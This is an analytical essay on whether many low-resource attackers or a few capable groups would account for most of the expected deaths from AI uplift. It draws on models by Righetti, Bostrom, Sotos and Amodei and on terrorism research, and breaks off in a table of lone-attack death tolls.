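# Whether many low-resource attackers drive the expected harm from AI uplift

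## The claim and its terms

AI developers and security researchers use "uplift" to mean the help an AI system gives someone trying to do harm. One argument is that many attackers with few resources could account for more of the expected deaths from uplift than the few capable groups and states do. Killing on a large scale has so far taken rare expertise, money and organisation, and few of the people who have those things want to kill. If AI systems supply the expertise to anyone who asks, the main limit left on catastrophe is the number of people who want to cause one. Most of those people are probably individuals with little money and no organisation behind them. Each may have only a tiny chance of success, but their numbers could more than make up for that.

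The computer scientist Bill Joy wrote some 25 years ago that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups cause mass destruction without large facilities or rare materials. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, quotes Joy in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and applies the point to AI. He writes that a person able to release a plague today is probably a highly educated biologist with a career to lose, and that such people rarely want to kill huge numbers for no benefit to themselves. An AI system that could guide an untrained person through the work would give the same ability to people who do have the motive. He thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as one becomes possible, but because the motive "only has to materialize once", he sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years.

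On this account, AI would speed up an older trend. According to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report by the think tank CSIS, the cost and expertise needed for biological weapons have been falling sharply for nearly a century. Developers already write safety thresholds with untrained users in mind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees firms converging on "non-expert uplift" as the point at which a model becomes dangerous in biology.

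### The actors

Discussions of the claim often fail to distinguish people who lack money from people who lack skill. A *low-resource actor* is one to five people with a small budget and no backing from a state or organisation, whatever their training. Low-resource actors are *novices* if they lack specialist training in the field of the attack and *skilled individuals* if they have it. A *lone attacker* is one to five people who attack without direction from an organisation or state. An *organised group* is a larger body outside government, such as a terrorist organisation or a cult, and a *state programme* can draw on a government's money and facilities.

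*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives rough sizes, including budgets, for five kinds of actor. Righetti, who works at the AI policy research institute GovAI, designed the scale for biological attacks, so the budgets may not fit other fields.

| Term | Righetti's category | Team and facilities | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | Non-expert individual(s) | 1–5 people, none with more than an undergraduate degree; a basic home set-up | $10,000–$1 million |
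| Skilled individual | Highly skilled individual(s) | 1–5 people with relevant PhDs; possible access to a university facility | $10,000–$1 million |
| Organised group | Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of relevant PhDs; a moderately sophisticated facility | $1–100 million |
| Organised group or state programme | Moderately capable group | More than tens of relevant PhDs; purpose-built facilities; plausibly a link to a state | $10 million–$1 billion |
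| Usually a state programme | Highly capable group | A world-class team; state-of-the-art facilities; probably a link to a state | $100 million–$10 billion |

Righetti counts Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, as a lone attacker, along with Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher whom investigators suspected of the 2001 letter attacks in the United States. Training needs its own column because Ivins worked in the field of the attack, while Kaczynski was highly educated in mathematics, which had little to do with his bombs. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, falls outside the definition because more than five of its members worked on its weapons.

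The budgets of these types overlap more than the table suggests. Righetti collects estimates that Aum spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, while state biological programmes cost $30 million in South Africa, $80 million in Iraq and $35 billion in the Soviet Union. Al-Qaeda spent roughly $900,000 on the plot of September 11, 2001, which would fit within a low-resource budget. But unlike a lone attacker, al-Qaeda had an organisation that could choose people, train them and keep them to a plan.

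The types also differ enormously in size. Righetti roughly estimates that the people worldwide who could afford the equipment include 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 200 million others. Almost none of them would ever consider an attack.

### Expected harm

Comparing a large, weak population with a small, strong one takes a common measure, and expected harm is the usual choice. For each type of actor it multiplies four quantities, and then it adds up the types:

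**Expected harm = the sum, over actor types, of number × intent rate × chance of success × harm per success**

The number is how many people or groups belong to the type. The intent rate is the share of them who would try to cause mass death in a given year, usually stated per million people. The chance of success is the probability that an attempt works, and harm per success is the number of deaths if it does.

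Published models divide the same product into different factors. Righetti uses six, three of which (success in the laboratory, success in the practical operation, and the chance that an outbreak then takes hold) together make up the chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) measures harm in money and multiplies the number of actors who carry out a given type of attack by attempts per actor per year, probability of success and damage. The number of attempts matters a great deal for a cybercriminal who attacks every week, but it can usually be set to one for somebody planning a single mass killing.

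An example with invented numbers illustrates the product. Suppose a thousand determined novices each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, and one equally determined organised group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing the same. "Determined" means that the intent rate has already been applied. A thousand determined novices might be what remains of a billion people at an intent rate of one per million.

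| Case | Attempts | Chance of success per attempt | Deaths per success | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| One organised group | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Novices with a lower chance | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1,000 |
| One group with a deadlier weapon | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 10,000 |

Each novice is a hundred times less likely to succeed than the group, but there are a thousand novices, so they account for ten times as many expected deaths. If each novice's chance of success were 1 in a million, the expected deaths from the novices and the group would be equal, and below that the group would account for more. They would also be equal if the original chances of success stayed the same but the group's weapon would kill ten times as many people.

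The ranking therefore depends on a tenfold difference in a very small probability, which experience can hardly settle. If a thousand novices tried every year, the higher chance would yield about one success a century and the lower about one every thousand years. Several decades without a success would be consistent with either chance. In a safety report on its model Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind estimates added expected harm but calls its estimates highly uncertain because historical and empirical data are lacking.

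An expected 10,000 deaths can also come from very different distributions of outcomes. If the thousand novices succeed or fail independently, there is about a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that a million people do. Alternatively, there may be only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the task is within any novice's reach, but if it is, each novice has a 1 in 100 chance of success. The expected deaths are again 10,000, but the likely outcomes are now either no successes or about ten. I suspect that much of the disagreement about novices resembles this second case, since people who doubt the danger tend to doubt that novices could do the work at all.

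The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of "easy nukes", nuclear weapons that anybody could build, is an extreme case of the formula. Nearly anyone who tried would succeed, so the expected harm would depend on how many people there are, how many of them would try, and how much each would destroy.

### What uplift changes

Strictly, uplift is how much AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A chatbot therefore gives no uplift if it only repeats what the person could have found in a minute with a search engine.

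It also matters whether the increase is stated in percentage points or as a multiple. Suppose an AI system adds ten percentage points to everybody's chance of finishing some task. A specialist's chance rises from 50% to 60%, a gain of one fifth, while a novice's rises from 1% to 11%, an elevenfold increase. Each group's expected harm grows by the same factor as its chance of success, so the novices' contribution grows far more in proportion. If the system instead doubled everybody's chance, total harm would double and each group's share would stay the same. A general rise in capability is therefore not enough to make the claim true. Either low-resource actors must already account for most of the expected harm, or AI must multiply their contribution by more than everyone else's.

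AI can do that through any of the four factors, and writers often stretch "uplift" to cover them all. It might let more people attempt an attack by lowering the cost, which Righetti notes but leaves out of his model. It might raise the intent rate by making a kind of attack more prominent in people's minds. Most attention goes to the chance of success, which AI might raise by coaching attackers in technical work or helping them plan. Harm per success could grow if AI helped attackers find a more damaging weapon or reach better-defended targets.

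Murray and colleagues name some of these effects in cybercrime: "efficacy uplift" for a better chance of success, "volume uplift" for more attacks, and "target uplift" for larger and better-defended victims. Across their nine models, all four factors contributed to the rise in risk, and AI did not consistently help either low-skill or high-skill attackers more. These results come from judgements by experts and by language models standing in for experts, and the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. They are still some evidence against assuming that AI must mainly help unskilled attackers.

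The claim is also ambiguous between the harm that AI adds and the total harm, including what AI adds. Righetti chose to study lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. If AI raised the expected deaths from novices from 10 to 1,500, and those from organised groups from 1,000 to 2,000, novices would account for most of the increase and groups for most of the total. A developer deciding whether to release a model would look first at the increase, while a government dividing its security budget would care more about the total.

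### Spreading capability and raising the ceiling

AI might bring existing capabilities to more people, or it might let the most capable people do things that nobody can do now. Sandbrink (2023) drew this distinction in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* by comparing two kinds of tool. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, gather scattered knowledge, explain it to non-experts and help them when an experiment fails. Biological design tools learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins or other agents. Sandbrink expected language models mainly to spread existing capabilities and design tools mainly to raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the most harm anyone could cause. When both kinds of tool are available, more people can reach that higher ceiling. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in its account of an expert discussion, calls these two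 effects "diffusion" and "amplification".

The claim that many low-resource attackers drive expected harm is about the spread of capability. In the formula, spreading capability raises the chance of success for the attacker types with the most people. Raising the ceiling on capability increases the harm per success, at first for the few who can use the new tools. Righetti's estimate mostly covers the spread of known skills, so he suggests reading it as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at a given level of capability.

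The distinction between the two is not sharp. Sandbrink noted that design tools could also lower barriers if their designs came to work without laboratory testing, and that language models could make design tools easier to use. He also suggested that if AI makes difficult laboratory work look achievable, more people may try it, whether or not the tool is as good as they think. That would raise the intent rate even where the true uplift was small.

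"Spreading" can mean that capability passes from states to organised groups, or from those groups to individuals. Brookings' *Democratizing harm*, a think-tank report on AI outside state hands, describes drones, cyberattacks and online information operations moving from well-resourced states to a wider range of users. Its examples of those users are terrorist, hacking and drug-trafficking groups, which are mostly organised groups as defined above. Their gaining this capability is weak evidence that it will also reach a person working alone, who has nobody to share the work with.

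### Three positions

Some people argue that AI will raise the chance of success for so many people that, even if very few of them intend harm, they will cause more expected harm than the small number of highly capable attackers. Sceptics reply that hardly anyone acting alone would choose such an attack and persist with it, and that those who did would nearly always fail. Others think most of the harm will come from skilled individuals, organised groups or states, because they can finish difficult work and AI makes them more capable too.

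The last two views are compatible, and people often hold both, but they are separate claims. Lone novices could be a serious danger in absolute terms and still account for a small part of the total expected harm. Skilled individuals are also low-resource attackers when measured by budget. If they posed most of the risk, the claim about low-resource attackers would be right, even though these attackers wouldn't be the untrained loners it usually brings to mind.

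Positions in the debate also don't divide neatly. Amodei says the best objection to his argument is that few bad actors might actually use such help, though he thinks this is flimsy protection. He also says we should likely worry substantially more about misuse of AI to seize power, probably by larger and more established actors, than about destruction by individuals or small groups. Seizing power is partly a different kind of harm, which a count of deaths would miss. A 2026 article in TIME objects that safety work on weapons of mass destruction focuses too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and pays far less attention to every other scenario.

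Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked much the same question in *Who Should We Fear More*, before chatbots were part of it: do the many low-resourced actors or the few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk? They modelled an attack as a chain of steps, each of which the attacker has to complete. In their model, a successful attack is likely to come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but weak actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

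## The case that danger grows with the number of capable people

The argument that danger grows with the number of capable people predates chatbots by more than two decades. Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made it in *Why the future doesn't need us*. The weapons of the twentieth century had depended on rare materials, guarded information or large programmes, but he thought knowledge alone would be enough to do great harm with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

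His argument relies heavily on self-replication. A bomb goes off once, but an organism or machine that copies itself can keep spreading after its maker stops working, so the damage doesn't depend on how much the maker can build. The developers had changed too. Governments had produced the older weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the newer technologies for sale and stood to make no profit from publicising the dangers.

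Joy also noticed that the ability has to reach somebody who wants to use it. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over 17 years, and Joy thought the world was lucky that he was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Joy thought the breakthrough behind molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost any product out of molecules, would quite likely come within 20 years, but it hasn't. Still, the argument depends on only one technology spreading destructive power, and biology still could.

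Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, made the role of numbers more explicit. The best-known image for his argument, from an article in Times Higher Education, is a world with "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", where one irrational act or one mistake could be enough to cause catastrophe. Just before the launch of his 2003 book *Our Final Century?*, Times Higher Education reported his warning that in 20 to 25 years ordinary individuals would hold power comparable to that of nuclear-armed states. That period ends in about 2028. He thought the danger could come from people other than religious extremists. In a lecture covered by Physics Today's *Is humanity on the eve of destruction?* (2006), he worried about people with the mentality of an arsonist or a writer of computer viruses, and said that with this power "just one could be too many".

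Rees's version covers accidents as well as attacks, which makes it harder to test as a claim about attackers. In 2017 he bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event starting by the end of 2020. According to UnHerd, the bet was still unsettled after its term ended, when COVID-19 had spread around the world and people were disputing its origin. Even if Rees had clearly won because of a laboratory accident, that would not have been evidence that anyone wanted to cause a pandemic.

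### Easy nukes

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) states the argument most carefully. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for moderately harmful ones, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He illustrates a black ball by imagining one fact about nuclear physics were different.

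In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb takes several kilograms of material that is very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with a few common household objects. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea further. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the excluded physicists would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the same result on their own. No government could have collected every piece of an everyday material. Eventually people would have started destroying cities out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

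Bostrom draws a general hypothesis from the story. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

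- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems when states' vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

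For small attackers, what matters most is that policing is limited and that some people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Poor global governance matters more for arms races and climate change, which Bostrom treats as other kinds of vulnerability.

Even a tiny residual of people whom no punishment would deter is dangerous if billions of people are capable of mass destruction. Suppose that only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do it. That is not very alarming when there are only a handful of such actors, but if billions of people had a comparable power, thousands would choose to use it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that the residual is more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, but he offers no data for this figure. In the easy-nukes world, a few hundred people who each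 destroyed one city would be enough to cause a devastation that none of them could have caused alone, and they wouldn't have to know of each other. Bostrom also expects the first attack to make the option more prominent and so produce more attackers.

A weapon that is harder to make can still threaten civilisation if each use does enough damage. Bostrom imagines a case in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive that, although a group like Aum Shinrikyo would become considerably more dangerous. If the same five people could instead produce, in a year, a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because one success anywhere would be enough.

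The biological case supports the argument from numbers less than it seems to. A team of five fits the definition of a low-resource actor, but Bostrom's examples of people who would have used such a weapon, Aum and al-Qaeda, were both organised groups. If a year's work by five people could kill billions, the world would be in serious danger even if no lone attacker ever tried. Large numbers are essential in the original easy-nukes case, where each attack destroys one city and it takes hundreds of attacks to bring down a civilisation.

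Bostrom also estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from this kind of technology by only about 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a future technology. It might take one, a thousand or a million, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual shrinks it by only 0.3 orders of magnitude. That would prevent catastrophe in a tenth of cases if the required number could lie anywhere within a range of three orders of magnitude, and in a twentieth if the range covers six.

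That reasoning applies once almost anyone can use the technology. While only specialists can, halving the share who are willing reduces the risk much more. If 200,000 people are able and one in a million is willing, there is about an 18% chance that at least one person is both, and halving the willing share lowers that to just under 10%. Bostrom allows for an early period like this, when screening the staff of certain laboratories could make a real difference. In a reply to him, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalisation. On these figures, his proposal would do the most good before the ability had spread.

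### The missing trend

The economist Robin Hanson answered Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that he had heard many people in the technology world claim that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, aircraft, hacking or financial crashes, but had not yet seen anyone produce a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

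Hanson added two remarks by other people to the post. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, whose later model with Nelson compares weak and powerful actors, had looked at a theoretical index of weapons' lethality. The index rose very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

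Hanson's post also cites the legal maxim that "bad cases make bad law". An unlikely but extreme scenario can seem to justify much more government control, and Bostrom's leads towards pervasive surveillance. But in other unlikely and extreme scenarios, governments with that much control cause the disaster. Hanson doubts that anyone can reliably weigh such scenarios against each other.

The best reply to the point about data is that the kind of danger Bostrom describes begins with a discovery, so there may be no trend beforehand. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, who said that the atomic bomb would never go off and that he spoke as an expert in explosives. Leahy did know a lot about explosives, but nobody could have learned from their history that a few kilograms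 of the right metal would destroy a city, because the bomb depended on new physics.

Nielsen also argues that a simple and ruinous process may exist even though nobody and nothing has stumbled on it. Chance explores only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. People who understand a subject search it deliberately, which is how new weapons usually come about, so the absence of accidents is little guide to what such a search would find.

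This reply shows that a flat record is compatible with great danger, but not that the danger exists. One could defend a claim about almost any imagined catastrophe the same way. Bostrom himself calls his hypothesis an open question.

Hanson's objection is also stronger against claims about AI than against easy nukes. If AI mainly spreads skills that some people already have, no surprising discovery is needed, and the change should show up gradually in tests of what untrained people can do with its help. Such tests could supply part of the data series that Hanson asked for. Sandberg's remark about support teams suggests that the tests should check whether an AI system could do much of a team's work. If small actors have stayed weak because the worst weapons need a team, such a system would remove what has kept the trend flat.

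### A formula for survival

John Sotos, a physician in the California National Guard, turned the argument into a formula. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) estimates how long civilisations last, partly to explain why astronomers have found no others. In its model, E actors each control some means of ending civilisation. Each has a probability P of triggering it in a given year, and civilisation ends the first time one of them does.

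In any year, one actor refrains with probability 1 − P. If the actors are independent, all E of them refrain with probability (1 − P) multiplied by itself E times. Surviving for y years means getting through y such years in a row:

**Chance of surviving to year y = (1 − P)^(Ey)**

To find the median survival time, set this chance to one half and solve for y, which gives y = ln(0.5) / (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is very nearly −P. Since ln(0.5) is about −0.7, the minus signs cancel:

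**Median survival ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)**

Only the product of E and P matters. Multiplying the number of capable actors by a thousand has the same effect as making each actor a thousand times more dangerous.

To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 585,000 articles with more than 1.5 million author names. About 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more articles, and he used these authors as a stand-in for the people who could exploit some future civilisation-ending technique. Median survival is then about 39 years if P is 1 in 10 million a year, and about 390 years if P is 1 in 100 million.

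These estimates assume conditions that do not yet exist. The 39 years would begin once such a technique existed and 180,000 people could use it. Sotos puts the present value of E at about two, for the leaders of the United States and Russia, and says that the number of people who actually engineer organisms is far smaller than his count of authors.

He also recommends looking at the time until the risk reaches a low level such as 1%, because defences take years to develop. The formula gives these times for several combinations:

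| Capable actors (E) | Yearly probability for each (P) | Time until a 1% chance of catastrophe | Median survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10 years | 700 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 7 months | 39 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 100 million | 6 years | 390 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 10 years | 700 years |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 4 days | 8 months |

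The bottom two rows have the same P. If a technique spread from a million specialists to a billion ordinary people and the new people were no more malicious than the specialists, median survival would fall from seven centuries to less than a year.

The formula can also compare a large group with a small one. Suppose that two national leaders each have a 1% chance per year of starting a civilisation-ending war. Their combined E × P is 0.02. For 180,000 biologists at 1 in 10 million each, it is 0.018, so the two groups would be about equally dangerous. At 1 in 100 million each, the biologists would pose about a tenth of the leaders' risk. The formula therefore can't show that the larger group is more dangerous until somebody has found values for P.

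Sotos generalised a 2013 model by Cooper. Cooper assumed a population of 10 billion, growing by 2% a year, in which each person had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing a biological agent. Each agent killed half the population on average. The mean time to extinction was 8,000 years, which at first seems much more reassuring than Sotos's result.

But if each of 10 billion people had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of making a release, there would be about 1,000 releases in the first year. Cooper's model reaches 8,000 years because it counts humanity as extinct only when fewer than 4,000 people remain. As the population collapses, so does the number of potential attackers, and with 10 million people left there would be about one release a year. For most of the 8,000 years, presumably only a small remnant would be alive. If the first release counted as the end, as it does in Sotos's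 model, the same inputs would give a median survival time of about six hours.

### What the formula assumes

The assumption that a trigger never fails makes the largest difference. Sotos's model fixes two of the four factors in expected harm, setting the chance of success to one and the harm to the end of civilisation. If only one attempt in 100 worked, the median of 39 years would become 3,900 years, and if one in 1,000 worked, it would become 39,000 years. Sotos can answer that E is supposed to include only actors who can manage the whole task, from making the weapon to delivering it. That definition is fair, but under it a count of people who have published on genetic techniques is not a good estimate of E, because writing papers about such techniques takes far less capability than using one to end civilisation.

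The actors probably aren't independent either. Killers copy one another. Amodei points out that serial killing was a grotesque fashion in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings later replaced it, though no change in technology explains the shift. Imitation can raise the total number of attempts, but for a given total, clustering makes the first attempt come later. If attempts always came in groups of ten, they would fall on a tenth as many dates. A failed attack might also lead governments to tighten controls before anyone tried again. So for a fixed average number of attempts, assuming independence is more likely to make the estimated time too short than too long.

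E and P will also change over time. If E grows by 2% a year, the 39 years shrink to about 29 and the 390 to about 110. AI could instead raise E suddenly. If the number of capable people rose a hundredfold, from 180,000 to 18 million, the same P would give a median of about five months. Sotos counts a working defence as a reduction in E, but he doubts that defences would keep E at zero for long, since an attacker needs only one method that nobody has countered yet, and a remedy has to reach people before the damage is done. His doubts are reasonable, but the model has no term for how quickly defences improve.

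Nothing in the model supports any particular value of P. Sotos chose his values to illustrate the formula, and Cooper's 1 in 10 million was also an assumption. This is a serious gap, because if P were 100 times lower, the model would predict that civilisation lasts 100 times longer. Researchers have tried to estimate how many people want to cause mass death, but Sotos's P also includes accidents, folly and badly designed equipment, so even a reliable count would cover only part of it.

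Sotos argues that his figures are, if anything, too optimistic. His simple model gives everyone the same P, and he says survival times would be shorter if P varied around that average. Whether this is right depends on what varies.

Differences between actors raise the total risk if the average probability stays fixed. Two actors who each have a 50% chance of triggering catastrophe both refrain 25% of the time. If one has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the average is the same, but both refrain only 9% of the time. The effect almost disappears when the probabilities are very small. If one of the 180,000 authors accounted for the entire yearly risk of 1.8% and the rest were harmless, median survival would fall from 39 years by only about four months. Sotos gives the example of a single person who is certain to act, and that person would indeed end civilisation within a year. But one such person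 also raises the average among 180,000 people to 1 in 180,000, and the simple model already gives a median of eight months at that average.

If everyone has the same P and we don't know what it is, the uncertainty instead raises civilisation's chance of survival. Suppose that P is equally likely to be 1 in 100 million or 19 in 100 million, an average of 1 in 10 million. Civilisation has an 84% chance of lasting a century in the safer case and a 3% chance in the more dangerous one. The average is 43%, compared with 17% if P were known to be exactly 1 in 10 million. The median survival time also rises, from 39 years to about 65.

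This second effect is much larger in practice, because nobody knows P to within a factor of ten. So Sotos's figures are not a best case. The uncertainty barely changes the risk in the coming year, which is about 1.8% either way, but it does change the longer-run risk, because each year without an attack makes the lower value of P more likely. If P is the lower value, the world could live with the technique for centuries.

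### Ability and motive

Every actor in Sotos's model has the same P, but Amodei suspects that ability and destructive motive are negatively correlated, since people trained well enough to release a plague tend to be stable and to have careers to lose. He fears that AI will give the ability to people who have the motive. He thinks exceptions such as Kaczynski and Ivins become famous because they are so unusual.

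An example with invented numbers shows how much the correlation between expertise and motive matters. Suppose that, of a billion adults, 1,000 want to kill on a vast scale and 180,000 have the necessary expertise. If expertise and motive were unrelated, we should expect 0.18 people to have both. If experts were ten times less likely than others to have the motive, we should expect 0.018. If AI then gave everyone the expertise, all 1,000 people with the motive would have both under either assumption.

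The negative correlation therefore affects how safe the world was before AI, but not how dangerous it becomes afterwards. In this example, the number of people with both ability and motive grows about 5,600-fold without the correlation, in line with the number of experts, and about 56,000-fold with it. If Amodei is right about the past, the scarcity of attacks by experts is a poor guide to what would happen once everyone had their skills. The argument from numbers holds even if he is wrong, provided that AI does give people the ability.

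Studies have found that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to count against a negative correlation between ability and motive. Amodei replies in a footnote that this could be a selection effect. If an attack takes a lot of skill, the people who carry it out will be skilled, however rare the motive is among skilled people. Crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings, have different perpetrators, and he predicts that mass-casualty attacks would follow the same pattern if AI removed the need for skill.

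The reply is logically sound, but it makes the theory harder to check, because a record of successful attacks would look much the same with or without the correlation. Testing the theory would require studying people who wanted to attack but failed or never started, and checking whether the kinds of attack that are already easy are common.

Amodei thinks this danger would come from an AI system that guides an ordinary person through a process lasting weeks or months and helps whenever something goes wrong, much as a support technician helps a customer with a computer. He doesn't think a chatbot's answer to a single question would be enough. He adds that AI may also enable experts to cause more destruction than they could before.

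Amodei has another reason for expecting small actors to matter most. To seize power, an actor has to become stronger than everyone else, so the strongest actors are the main worry. An actor doesn't need that strength to cause destruction if attack is easier than defence. Defenders then have to stop every attacker, and Amodei expects most attackers to be small. He thinks this is the situation in biology, where an agent spreads by itself while detection, vaccines and treatment have to reach huge numbers of people quickly. He is more hopeful that defenders can keep up in cybersecurity. The argument from numbers would be much weaker in biology too if defences there became good enough.

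Amodei's argument is weakest where it assumes that AI can supply discipline as well as skill. A model can explain a procedure and correct mistakes, but the person still has to keep going for months. If violent loners tend to be impulsive or unstable, those traits may stop them from finishing. People with the motive would then still be less likely to have the ability, even if everyone had expert advice. Amodei grants that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience, and that they may dislike a weapon that could infect them, is hard to aim at chosen victims and doesn't fit the military fantasies many of them have.

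Amodei answers that motives change unpredictably and that some ideological terrorists put great time and effort into their plans. He gives the September 11 hijackers as an example. They were patient, but they also had al-Qaeda's organisation supporting them.

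## The case that lone attackers are too few and too ineffective

The attacker Amodei fears would have to want mass death, work alone for months and carry out the attack. Sceptics doubt that more than a handful of such people exist. They point to the history of terrorism, in which attackers are rare, most attacks kill nobody, and attackers often don't seem to care much about killing efficiently.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* (2010) a few days after a failed car bombing in New York's Times Square. He gave three reasons why attacks are rare. There are very few terrorists. Organising a plot is much harder than carrying out the attack, because the plotters have to find people and materials without anybody making a mistake. Even the September 11 attacks barely succeeded. Finally, minor attacks had lost their value to groups like al-Qaeda,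 because after September 11 only something spectacular would impress their supporters. In a follow-up post, *9/11 Made us Safer?*, Schneier ranked the shortage of terrorists first.

The other two reasons apply mainly to organisations. A person acting alone has no conspiracy to hold together and may have no supporters to impress. Schneier grants that for a loner who wants to go out with a bang, "terrorism is easy". The successful attacks he lists, including the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood and the 2001 anthrax letters, were largely the work of people acting alone. His case about lone attackers therefore rests on their small number. He is talking about guns and bombs, though, and does not imply that a loner could easily start an epidemic.

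John Mueller, a political scientist known for arguing that governments and the public exaggerate the threat of terrorism, is also sceptical about nuclear terrorism. Righetti cites Mueller's 2009 analysis of it and a 2006 one by Matthew Bunn as an example of experts using similar models and reaching vastly different conclusions. This can happen when a plot has many steps, because moderate disagreements about each step multiply. If a plot has ten steps, plotters with a 50% chance at each succeed about once in 1,000 tries, while plotters with an 80% chance at each succeed about once in nine, a roughly hundredfold difference.

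Multiplying the steps' probabilities like this also assumes that the steps are independent, which tends to underestimate the chance of success. Righetti gives the example of a surgeon who has completed ten operations without a mistake. She is probably better than average, so her eleventh is also more likely to go well. Similarly, a plotter who has completed the first nine steps is more likely to complete the tenth than a random beginner.

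### Terrorism as belonging

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern has a more general explanation for why terrorists do so little damage. In *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, he rejects what the political scientist Max Abrahms calls the strategic model, in which people with fixed political goals turn to violence because they expect it to work. It hardly ever does. Abrahms found that none of 28 well-known terrorist campaigns had achieved its policy goals by attacking civilians. In a larger study of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006, only 4% got what they demanded. Groups also tend to carry on after years of failure, and they often fight rivals who share their goals more than they fight their declared enemy.

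Gwern concludes that people become terrorists mainly for friendship, status and a sense of belonging. The psychologist Ariel Merari's team interviewed the families of 32 of 34 suicide bombers in Israel and the Palestinian territories. The bombers had been ordinary in education, wealth and personality. Merari held the recruiting organisations mainly responsible, because their trainers worked with cells of three to six people to build a shared commitment to die. Money doesn't seem to explain membership, since RAND researchers who studied the financial accounts of al-Qaeda in Iraq found that its members were giving up at least half their lifetime income.

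If people join violent groups for company, that supports the claim that lone attackers are few, because someone who wants comrades has little reason to spend a year plotting alone. But nearly all the evidence concerns groups, and it can't show that those who do act alone are ineffective. A person who attacks alone has given up the company that supposedly draws others in, so something else must be driving him.

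Gwern's companion essay, *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, even uses lone killers as its examples of competence. Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway by himself, while the ten men who attacked Mumbai in 2008, with training and live advice from handlers in Pakistan, killed more than 173, or about 17 each. Gwern argues that groups would copy attackers like Breivik if they mainly wanted to kill, and that they prefer elaborate plots because these are more fun to plan together. This is a criticism of organisations, and it leaves open how dangerous a determined loner could be.

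### Death tolls

The deadliest lone attacks have killed dozens of people and occasionally more than a hundred. The table includes the Oklahoma City bombing because a lone attack, as defined earlier, can involve up to five people.

| Attack | Deaths |
| --- | --- |
| Daegu, South Korea, 2003 | 192 |
| Oklahoma City, United States, 1995 | 168 |
| Nice, France, 2016 | 86 |
| Oslo and Utøya, Norway, 2011 | 77 |
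| Las Vegas, United States, 2017 | 60 |
| Orlando, United States, 2016 | 49 |

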